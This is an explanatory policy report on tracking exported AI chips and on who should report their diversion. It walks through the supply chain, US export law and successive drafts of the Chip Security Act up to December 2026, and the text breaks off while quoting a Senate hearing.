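# Who should track and report exported AI chips: chip designers, exporters or the firms that run them

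## How AI chips reach a data centre, and what export law already asks of each firm

Advanced AI chips are the processors that data centres use to train and run large AI models. The United States has restricted their export since October 2022 through controls run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. The controls exist for military reasons. According to BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the chips could be used for military intelligence and work on weapons of mass destruction. A covered chip is an advanced AI chip that falls under these controls, or a server containing one.

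The controls can permit some chip sales, even to China. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences case by case for sales to China of chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user that the authorization for its export does not allow.

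Very few firms have a legal duty to track where a chip goes after it leaves its seller. Congress is considering a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would create such a duty. The dispute is over whether it should fall on chip designers, exporters or the firms that run the data centres where the chips end up.

### How much diversion there is

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence of any chip diversion. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told lawmakers that diversion is "a fact," according to Quartz. The published evidence supports Kessler, though the amount diverted is very uncertain.

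*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, gives the best current estimate of how much was smuggled into China through the end of 2025. It puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

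Epoch estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways. It first added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure because some claims may be false or overstated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each seems to handle, which gave a median of about 700,000.

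The two figures are not fully independent, since both rely on press investigations and some of the same chips probably appear in both. The weakest input is the detection rate. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists find between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 per cent, using tax evasion and corporate fraud as reference points. Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the catalogue, and no court has yet ruled on most of the allegations. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the trade is large, but it is too uncertain to establish whether the total is closer to 400,000 or a million.

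The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, again with a very wide range. Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on smugglers being caught. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is large, although two countries' trade figures can differ for mundane reasons.

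### One server, from design to use

A hypothetical server with eight AI chips, bound for a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, would cost about $250,000. That estimate uses the price per chip in one alleged scheme in Epoch's catalogue, which involved some 80,000 chips at a total manufacturer's price of $2.5 billion.

A chip designer, such as Nvidia or AMD, usually pays another firm to fabricate its chips. That firm is most often TSMC of Taiwan, which made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In this example the designer owns the finished chips and is the only customer for them that the fabricator knows of. Nobody can log into a chip that has not yet been installed, but each chip already carries a secret cryptographic key that it can later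 use to prove its identity.

A server maker in California buys the eight chips, builds the machine and tests it. Its engineers have full control of the hardware for a few days. The machine's route from there depends on the sales channel. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy straight from the chip designer, some from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and some through distributors and resellers. A company that sells directly to a data centre at least knows who its customer is, but the server in this invented example goes through distributors and resellers.

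The server maker sells the server to a distributor in Singapore. Only a few big distributors matter in this trade, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and they supply resellers and rarely sell to the final customer. The distributor now owns the server and knows which reseller will take it. Nobody can log into the server, because it is boxed in a warehouse with no power or network connection. The server maker may have the name of an eventual customer on a form, but it got that name from somebody else.

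The reseller is a small firm in Kuala Lumpur, one of many around the world. It owns the server for perhaps a fortnight and never switches it on. It chooses who gets the server next, and servers tend to go missing at this stage. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country, somebody relabels them and ships them on to China, and the shell company disappears. Epoch estimates that smuggled hardware may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which on this server is an extra $125,000 to $250,000 before costs.

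If the reseller is honest, the server reaches Johor. The operator, the company that runs the data centre, buys it, installs it in a rack and plugs it in. The operator then has technical access to the server, so it can query it, log into it, update it and inspect it in person. Checking a chip's location over a network also becomes possible only at this stage because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, a chip in transit or in a warehouse cannot respond to a signal.

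The operator then rents the eight chips to a start-up, which logs in to use them every day but does not own them. The start-up is the end user, the party that finally uses the chips, unless it is renting time on them to someone else without the operator's knowledge. Four sales and a rental contract separate the chip designer from the start-up.

Each firm knows its next buyer but often little beyond that, and almost no one has technical access to the chips until after the final sale. Most of the disagreement about who should report comes from this mismatch.

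### Export, re-export and transfer

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the US Export Administration Regulations, defines three kinds of event in the server's journey (definitions as in force on 7 April 2026). An export is a shipment out of the United States, such as the flight from California to Singapore. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as the lorry journey from Singapore to Malaysia. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. If the Johor operator sold the server to a neighbour in the same building, that would be a transfer even if the server didn't move.

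Goods that only pass through a country count as exported to their final destination, so a server maker that knows a machine is going on to Johor cannot treat Singapore as the destination. Avellar and Grunewald use "exporter" for anyone who makes any of the three moves. This broad sense is more useful here because the firm that diverts a chip is often a foreign company that never shipped anything from America.

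The regulations cover goods inside the United States, US-origin goods anywhere in the world, and certain foreign-made products that derive from specified American technology or software. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore be covered even if it never enters the United States. Whether a covered chip needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and the parties involved.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, the export regulations did not directly control cloud access to chips as of July 2026. Epoch leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate because Chinese customers may generally use computing power abroad, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. However, under guidance summarised in WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), a US person may need a licence to provide support or services that they know may help train AI models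 for parties headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Avellar and Grunewald describe this requirement more narrowly, as covering training that supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Another bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access.

### What a seller has to know

After a sale, a company's liability depends largely on what it knew. BIS's *Part 764*, which covers enforcement (in the version of 10 December 2025), prohibits anyone from selling, transporting, financing or servicing an item knowing that an export violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Wilful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a firm from exporting at all, which may be the more serious threat to a hardware company.

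"Knowledge" is wider here than in ordinary speech. It includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, and the authorities may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. In 2004 BIS proposed to rewrite the definition around what a reasonable person would know, but lawyers were still quoting the "high probability" wording more than twenty years later. By then the government had begun to enforce it more aggressively. In July 2025 the Justice Department and BIS announced a $140 million resolution with a seller of chip-design software over exports to China. According to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), a post on the university's compliance blog, the BIS settlement was based on what the company had reason to know and not just on what it actually knew.

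BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance explains what this means for sales staff. It centres on red flags, which are circumstances that should make a seller suspect that goods are headed somewhere they should not go. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Other flags fit the server trade better, such as a buyer who declines routine installation or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination, or a distributor's order for which nobody can say who will eventually own the equipment. In May 2025 BIS added red flags specific to AI chips. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* lists two of them: an order with no installation address, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure to run the chips.

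A seller that sees a red flag must inquire about it. If the answers do not resolve the concern, the seller should refrain from the deal or submit the facts to BIS and wait. BIS states that exporters who see no red flag may rely on what the customer tells them and have no duty to "go behind" it, unless a specific rule provides otherwise.

The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, states that BIS regulations require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain. The BIS guidance does not support that as a general rule. An order with no identifiable owner behind it calls for questions, but the server maker does not have to track the shipment if the order names a plausible data centre and nothing else about it is unusual.

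A seller also may not deliberately keep itself uninformed, which BIS calls self-blinding. BIS gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss where the product is going. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. The ban covers only information that comes to the firm "in the normal course of business", so a company may not cut off information it would have received anyway, but it need not gather more. This limit matters for AI chips because a chip designer that has never collected location data from its customers is not, at least on the face of it, self-blinding under this guidance.

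Foreign firms further down the chain are liable too. US agencies say that "the law follows the goods", a phrase Avellar and Grunewald quote in explaining who answers for a resold chip. If the reseller in Kuala Lumpur sends the server to Shenzhen without a required licence, it breaks American law just as a Californian firm would. BIS can impose a civil penalty by itself, but to put the owner on trial the Justice Department must indict him and get him extradited. To trace the server through the reseller's records, American officials would in practice need the foreign government's help. The designer and the server maker are not liable for the reseller's conduct unless they had knowledge of it.

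### Where reporting stops

If the reseller diverts the server on an order that raised no red flags, the server maker does not learn of the diversion and so has nothing to report.

Suppose that six months later a salesman at the server maker hears that the machine is running in Shenzhen. The company must not service it, but has few other duties. Under Part 764, a person who learns of a violation "may notify" BIS, and BIS adds that this is not a reporting requirement. The company does have to correct its own statements. If it told the government that the Johor operator was the end user, and it now has information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know otherwise, it must notify BIS in writing at once. If it suspects that it broke the rules itself, it has a reason to tell BIS, because BIS counts voluntary disclosure in a firm's favour and a deliberate decision to hide a significant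 apparent violation against it.

All of this depends on the salesman hearing something. A company that asks its customers many questions after delivery will learn more facts that it must act on than a competitor that asks few but does not actively avoid information. Present law does little to reward a company for asking.

The government's own records stop at about the same point. Exporters file shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and licence applications list quantities and end users. As Avellar and Grunewald note, these records show cumulative shipments, not which chips are in a given building today, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

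There are two exceptions, at opposite ends of the chain. Fabricators must send BIS quarterly reports about certain designers that order chips from them, so BIS learns who is having chips made but not where the chips go. Data Center Validated End Users, which are operators that BIS has approved in advance to receive covered chips, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. US law therefore already requires some operators to report, but only those that sought this status.

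### Where a chip is, who controls it and what it does

A report to BIS might cover where a chip is, who controls it, or what somebody is using it for, and the evidence for each is in a different place. For the server in Johor, the evidence of location is the serial number on the rack or a timed reply over the network. The evidence of control is in contracts, company registers and ownership records. The evidence of use, if there is any, is in the operator's allocation logs and bills and in what the customer declared when it signed up.

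Location is the easiest of the three to check but, by itself, the least informative. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Location reports would bear directly on the smuggling that Epoch measured, which consists of hardware that physically entered China. They would miss an in-country transfer, where the chip stays put but its user changes, and a rental, where only the customer changes.

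Use is harder than it sounds, even for the operator. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula by which a cloud provider could work out how much computing a customer has consumed:

$$\text{operations} = \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

If each of the eight chips can perform $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second and the start-up keeps them 40 per cent busy for 30 days, they perform about $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The operator can calculate this total from its own logs without reading any of the customer's data, but the total measures only quantity. A drug company and a weapons laboratory could produce the same number. Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptional amounts of computing, so a threshold on quantity would not catch them.

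### Four questions for any duty-holder

Before giving a firm a duty to report, regulators should ask what it can observe. A reseller can see who is buying from it, while the hardware itself is visible to the operator. A firm that must report on something it cannot see will repeat what it was told, so BIS will receive the customer's account from a second firm that hasn't verified it.

What a firm can change also matters. A server maker can refuse the next order, a chip designer can alter the software on its chips, and a data centre operator can cut off a tenant the same day. A distributor loses most of its influence over a particular server after shipping it.

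The firms also differ in whether they profit from diversion. The reseller in the example could gain up to $250,000 from one machine. A chip designer earns the same whether a chip ends up in Johor or Shenzhen, so it has no particular reason to smuggle and no strong commercial reason to check where its chips go. An operator that has joined the diversion scheme would be reporting on itself.

Last, the firms differ in how easily US law can reach them. A company in California has offices, bank accounts and executives that US authorities can reach with a subpoena. BIS can put pressure on a foreign operator that wants more American chips next year by threatening to cut it off, but that threat doesn't work on a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment.

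## What the Chip Security Act would require, and of whom

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of checking that exported AI chips have not gone to countries such as China. It is not yet law. Maggie Eastland reported in Bloomberg's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* on 4 December 2026 that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the final text.

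Earlier drafts are public, and they differ on who would report. In 2025 the bill would have required firms with an export licence to report. The 2026 drafts don't specify which firms would report, and the latest one from the bill's House sponsor would let Commerce decide whether anyone has to.

### 2025: licence holders report what they learn

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. As introduced, the bill gave Commerce 180 days from enactment to require that every covered chip have a location-verification mechanism before export, re-export or transfer. By the same deadline, Commerce had to require any firm with a licence or other authorization for such a move to report problems to BIS.

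A firm had to report "promptly" once it obtained "credible information" of any of three problems:

- the chip was somewhere other than the location on the licence application;
- the chip had gone to a user other than the one on the application;
- somebody had tampered with the chip or its security mechanism, or had tried to.

Suppose the server maker in California applied for the licence to export the server bound for Johor. The server maker would then have to report. The chip designer would not, because it sold its chips to the server maker inside the United States and so would hold no licence for this shipment. The reseller who sent the server on to Shenzhen without asking BIS would also have no duty to report, because he would hold no licence either.

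The 2025 wording would have closed one gap in present law by requiring a server maker that hears its machine is running in Shenzhen to tell BIS, which is now voluntary. But the duty applied only once a company had received such information, so the bill still gave companies no incentive to ask for it. The location checks might have supplied this information, but the bill did not specify who would receive their results.

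The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute for the whole bill, followed in July 2025. It kept the same duty-holder and trigger but extended the deadline to one year. It also introduced provisions that remain in later drafts: a list of acceptable mechanisms, an exclusion for firms that only fabricate chips, a clause on kill switches and a power for Commerce to waive the requirements.

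Huizenga then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to that year's defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from late August, again relied on licence holders to report credible information. It would have let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require licence holders to supply the information for it. Beside that clause, the drafters left a bracketed question about what record anyone had to maintain. The attempt failed, and the Act went back to committee.

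The group of firms that need licences has since grown. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 can require a data centre operator to get a licence if it starts using covered chips already on its site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. If Congress went back to the 2025 wording, some operators might therefore have to report too.

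### March 2026: a failed check becomes the trigger

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

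The new reporting clause worked differently. Laiba Rehman (2026) quotes it in full in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Commerce would have a year to issue a rule that "includes a reporting requirement", under which someone would have to inform BIS whenever a chip security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern.

Because of the double negative, the March text would require a firm to report when it no longer has evidence that nothing is wrong, whereas the 2025 drafts would have required a report when it had evidence of a problem.

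Suppose the server in Johor must answer a timed signal once a week and misses one. The server maker has no credible information that the server was diverted, so the 2025 wording would not require a report. The March wording would require the server maker to report the missed signal, so a smuggler could no longer prevent a report just by hiding the diversion. No report would be due if somebody fixed the problem within the "reasonable time" that the rule must allow for verifying or repairing the mechanism.

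The drawback is false alarms. In a hypothetical case, 100,000 covered servers are abroad, and 50 of them have gone to China and fail every check. If 1 per cent of the others failed a monthly check because of a power cut, a network fault or a botched software update, BIS would receive about 1,050 reports that month, and only about one in 21 would concern a real diversion.

Waiting for a second failure before reporting would make the reports much more reliable. If innocent faults occur at random each month, only about ten of the servers that were not diverted would fail twice in a row, while all 50 diverted servers would, so five out of six reports would be real. But the extra month would also give a shell company plenty of time to disappear. The bill sets no number for "reasonable time", so Commerce would have to weigh accuracy against speed when it defines the term.

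The new trigger is also narrower in one respect. The 2025 drafts covered any wrong location or wrong user, while the newer wording covers only illegal diversion to a "destination of concern", which the June 2026 draft defines as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds. Suppose the Johor operator sold the server to a neighbour in the same building without permission. The licence holder would have to report the sale under the 2025 wording once it had credible information, but not under the 2026 wording, as long as the server stayed in Malaysia and nobody tampered with it. Nor would the 2026 wording require a report if the server moved from Malaysia to Thailand, unless Commerce had listed Thailand. This is a loss, because a server can pass through a second harmless country on its way to China.

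The main drafts compare as follows.

| Draft | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Holder of an export licence or other authorization | Credible information of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | 180 days |
| July 2025 draft substitute | Licence or authorization holder | Credible information, as in May | One year |
| August 2025 defence amendment | Licence or authorization holder | Credible information, as in May | One year |
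| March 2026 committee text | No firm named in the reporting clause | A mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern | One year |
| 28 June 2026 amendment | Commerce to clarify | A failed confirmation, if Commerce decides to require reports | One year |

### What changed on 28 June

In June 2026 Huizenga drafted amendments to add the Act to the new defence bill. The 17 June version kept the March wording, under which the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement. Under the 28 June version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the rule "may include" one.

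Under the later wording, Commerce must still issue a rule and require a mechanism on exported chips, but it need not make anyone report when the mechanism fails. If Commerce didn't require reports, a firm that noticed a failed check would be about as free to stay silent as it is today. Commerce could still ask for information, but it would have to know whom to ask and when.

The 28 June draft also lets Commerce require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties, based on national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. For instance, Commerce could accept a signed statement from an American cloud company in Germany but require a network check from a little-known operator in Malaysia. The draft does not explicitly exempt allied countries or data centres without a network connection, and this flexibility is the closest it comes to giving them special treatment.

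The June draft also ties Commerce more closely to its own research than the March text did. The March text called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June draft calls for it to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce must send to Congress. Cautious recommendations could therefore lead to a weak requirement.

If the president signed the June wording into law on 20 December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress that report by 18 July 2027. Proposed regulations would be due by 16 September and the final rule by 20 December 2027. That would leave only 95 days for the public to comment and for Commerce to decide who has to do what.

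Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. Commerce would have two years to assess possible improvements, then up to two more to require them. Rehman says this could take about four years, compared with three under the May 2025 bill. That bill also said Commerce "shall" require any improvements it judged appropriate, while the 2026 drafts say it "may".

### Who has to do it

Descriptions of the bill differ on whom it covers. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, describes a requirement on "advanced chip manufacturers". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the official cost estimate for the March version, describes a requirement on exporters.

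The June draft does not clearly support either description. It directs Commerce to require any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred "to be secured by a chip security mechanism", but does not identify the firm that must secure it. The exporter is the natural candidate, since the requirement applies when a chip moves. But an exporter cannot add a location check to a chip unless the designer supplies the software, and cannot keep the check running after delivery unless the operator cooperates.

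The reporting clause also leaves open who must comply. While drafting the regulations, Commerce must ask for public comment on guidance to clarify "the categories of persons subject to this requirement", how firms should share information securely, and how they should submit notifications. Congress would leave Commerce to settle the central dispute, and every firm in the supply chain could argue that another is better placed to report.

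The draft does not direct Commerce to apply the mechanism requirements to companies that fabricate chips unless they also design them. TSMC would therefore not have to meet those requirements for the chips it makes for Nvidia, though Nvidia might.

Commerce's power to demand information would be much broader. The June draft would let it verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. To maintain that record, it could require information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. "Manufacture" covers fabricators, so Commerce could demand information from them even though the mechanism requirements exclude them. The 2025 drafts would have let it demand information only from licence holders.

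The list does not mention operating a chip. An operator would probably fall under "physical security" or "oversight", since it guards the building and manages the machines. It might argue that the clause covers only chips "being exported", not those that have already arrived. That reading fits poorly with keeping a record of each chip's current end user, but the wording does not rule it out. A start-up that only rents computing time is even harder to fit into the list.

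The record is optional. Rehman thinks it should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and could help verify a future AI treaty. The enforcement argument is strong, because without a list of which chips should be in a building, an inspector who finds 900 servers there cannot tell whether 100 are missing.

Breaking the Act or its regulations would count as a violation of existing export control law, so a firm that Commerce required to report would face serious penalties for failing to do so.

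### The four accepted mechanisms

A "chip security mechanism" need not be anything inside a chip. The June draft accepts four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site;
- periodic written attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
- delay-based location verification, in which a trusted server times a chip's reply to limit how far away it can be;
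- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern.

Under the June draft, Commerce could accept a yearly stock-take and a signature. That is less than the tagging of every exported chip that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the Act, has described, according to Eastland. The original bill required location verification, as did the drafts of July and August 2025, although those drafts also listed audits as acceptable. The 2026 wording requires verification only that a chip has not been diverted.

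Commerce's choice among these mechanisms would largely determine who carries the burden. For an audit, the operator would have to let auditors into its facilities. For a network check, the chip designer would have to supply software and the operator a working connection. A written attestation suits a company that owns and runs its own data centres, because the draft requires continuous control over the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A server maker that sold its machines through two middlemen would not have that control, so it could not honestly sign one.

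Under the attestation clause, a foreign company may attest if Commerce considers it reliable, but the condition about continuous control mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. Commerce would have to decide whether to hold foreign companies to the same standard.

How soon a problem triggers a report depends on the mechanism. A network check can fail on any day it runs, but a server that vanished the day after an annual audit might go unreported for twelve months. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, which gives a dishonest operator time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The draft does not require surprise visits, but nothing in the definition prevents them, so Commerce could require them in its rule.

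In the first round, Commerce may demand only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. A method still in the laboratory in December 2026 would have to wait for a later round. Nvidia and other members of an industry group had objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its software, which can track where processors are. That makes it harder to argue that no network check was feasible when the Act passed.

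### Limits and the waiver

Nothing in the June draft of the Act may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning. The draft's examples are kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. Many summaries describe this provision as a ban on kill switches, but the Act would not forbid Commerce to require them under other powers, and the same part of the draft preserves Commerce's existing enforcement authority.

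The list also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Nor does it direct Commerce to cover products not meant for AI data centres, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. Because of this last limit, a server bought for a data centre in Texas and then smuggled abroad might have no mechanism running on it when it leaves the country.

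The draft does not address chips that are already abroad when the rule takes effect. The mechanism requirement applies to chips being exported, re-exported or transferred, so a server already abroad would seem to be exempt until someone re-exports or transfers it. Most of the chips in Epoch's smuggling estimate were diverted from legal channels years before any rule could apply.

Commerce could waive any of the requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips not subject to the same requirements. It would also have to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and give Congress 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis.

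The 2025 version responded to the same worry about foreign competitors. The House's July draft allowed a waiver only after Commerce had tried to extend US controls to the competing foreign chips, and it required just seven days' notice. In both versions, the waiver is meant for when buyers are leaving for untracked chips from other countries. Neither a customer's status as an ally nor a data centre's lack of a network connection would be enough.

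### What it would cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimated on 1 May 2026 that the March version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The money would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time staff at BIS, at an average of $240,000 each a year. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress.

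That list of tasks does not include handling failed checks. In the hypothetical example above, BIS would receive about 1,050 reports a month, or 105 for each of the ten new employees, on top of their other work. Staff could handle many reports from one site together, and a good rule would screen out simple faults. Even so, ten people look like too few if Commerce chooses frequent network checks and wants someone to follow up every failure.

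The estimate also covered part of what the bill would cost companies. Federal law requires the budget office to identify new mandates on the private sector and compare their cost with a threshold, $214 million in 2026. Exporters of covered chips already need licences, and they have no presumption that BIS will approve them. The office therefore did not count new licence conditions as mandates, even if those conditions required expensive security mechanisms. It did find a mandate on firms that need no licence but help to produce, sell or transfer the chips, because Commerce could require them to supply information. It estimated that the cost of this mandate would be below the threshold.

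This finding is not evidence that tracking would be cheap, because the comparison left out the cost of the mechanisms themselves. The office also expected the information to be "readily available" to the firms that Commerce asked. That is plausible for a distributor's sales records. But the main dispute is whether a designer can readily find out where a server is now if its customer's customer bought it, and the office's expectation assumes that it can.

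### Progress to December 2026

Neither June amendment seems to have made it into the House's defence bill. Huizenga drafted his chip amendment as an addition to House Rules Committee Print 119-33, the starting text for the debate. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendments for the House floor, and the entry under his name concerns missile technology for Australia and the United Kingdom. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The House therefore does not appear to have voted on the sponsor's proposal to change "includes" to "may include".

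The U.S. Senate's Armed Services Committee reported its own defence bill, *S. 4784* (2026), on 15 June. A vote to begin debating it failed on 14 July, 50 to 46. The next day, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Banks, reported that a package of changes to the Senate bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports.

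By November the three measures were in the Senate version of the defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep them in the final bill. The Trump administration had discussed them with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Eastland described Scott's approval as the last that the measures needed from lawmakers negotiating the bill. Both chambers must still pass the final version and the president must sign it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

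The agreed text could come out within days. Even "minimal changes" could matter, because changing one verb could make it optional for Commerce to require reports. If the negotiators kept the wording that the House committee approved in March, Commerce would have to make somebody report failed checks and would have a year to decide who. If they took Huizenga's wording of 28 June, Commerce could require the checks and leave the reports voluntary.

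## The case for putting the duty on chip designers and exporters

Most supporters of the Chip Security Act want the firms that design and sell AI chips to find out where the chips go and tell the government when something looks wrong. FDD Action cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips reached China illegally in three months. It argues that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling on that scale unless companies are able and required to report. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) complained that Americans have no idea where their most important chips go.

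The argument for choosing designers and exporters, pieced together from several supporters, has five premises:

- a few designers supply nearly all covered chips;
- those designers control the chips' firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) and their secret keys;
- US law can reach them;
- they profit from each sale wherever the chip ends up;
- a duty to look would remove the reward for not looking.

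### Control

One argument for putting the duty on chip designers is that there are few of them. Nvidia leads the market, and only a handful of other companies, such as AMD, design competing chips. A server that goes missing in Kuala Lumpur may have passed through any of a great many resellers, but its chips almost certainly came from one of these designers. The US Commerce Department could contact every designer within a week, but it probably could not even list the resellers. The argument is much weaker for exporters, which range from large server makers to one-person trading companies.

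The premise that firmware could add a location check has good support. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank that backs the bill, noted in *The Chip Security Act* that Nvidia had acknowledged its processors can already collect and transmit the data such a check needs. The foundation inferred that an ordinary firmware update could add the check, perhaps even to chips already abroad. It pointed to a prototype for Nvidia's H100 that a few software engineers had built in weeks with off-the-shelf software. Bill Foster, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor in the House and a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

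A designer can also set conditions for its customers that a distributor would struggle to impose. Nvidia, for example, told foreign AI cloud companies to run its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free, already monitors more than 100,000 processors, and will supplement visits to customers' sites.

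But a designer that writes tracking software does not necessarily see the data it collects. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot find smuggled stock by itself. Supporters of a duty on designers can answer that Nvidia chose this design and could change it. That is a fair answer to a company that says it lacks the data, though it assumes that operators would accept the change.

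### The exporter's own promise

The best reason to give exporters a duty is that they have told the government where the chips are going. The 2025 drafts tied the report to the location on the licence application. The applicant supplied that location, so it is reasonable to make the applicant correct it.

Exporters may also hold sales records that a designer lacks. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that servers with Nvidia Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai were units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia a year earlier. A designer that sold Gigabyte loose chips might have known only that Gigabyte bought them.

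Because Gigabyte is not an American company, American investigators cannot subpoena its staff as easily as they can Nvidia's. Much of Washington's power over Gigabyte therefore comes from the company's need for more American chips.

### Profit and the reward for not looking

*The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that Congress should discount companies' objections because companies profit from every chip sold, "regardless of where it ends up". It quotes David Sacks, speaking as White House AI czar, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, similarly asked at a hearing on 3 December 2026 whether American companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's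 Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

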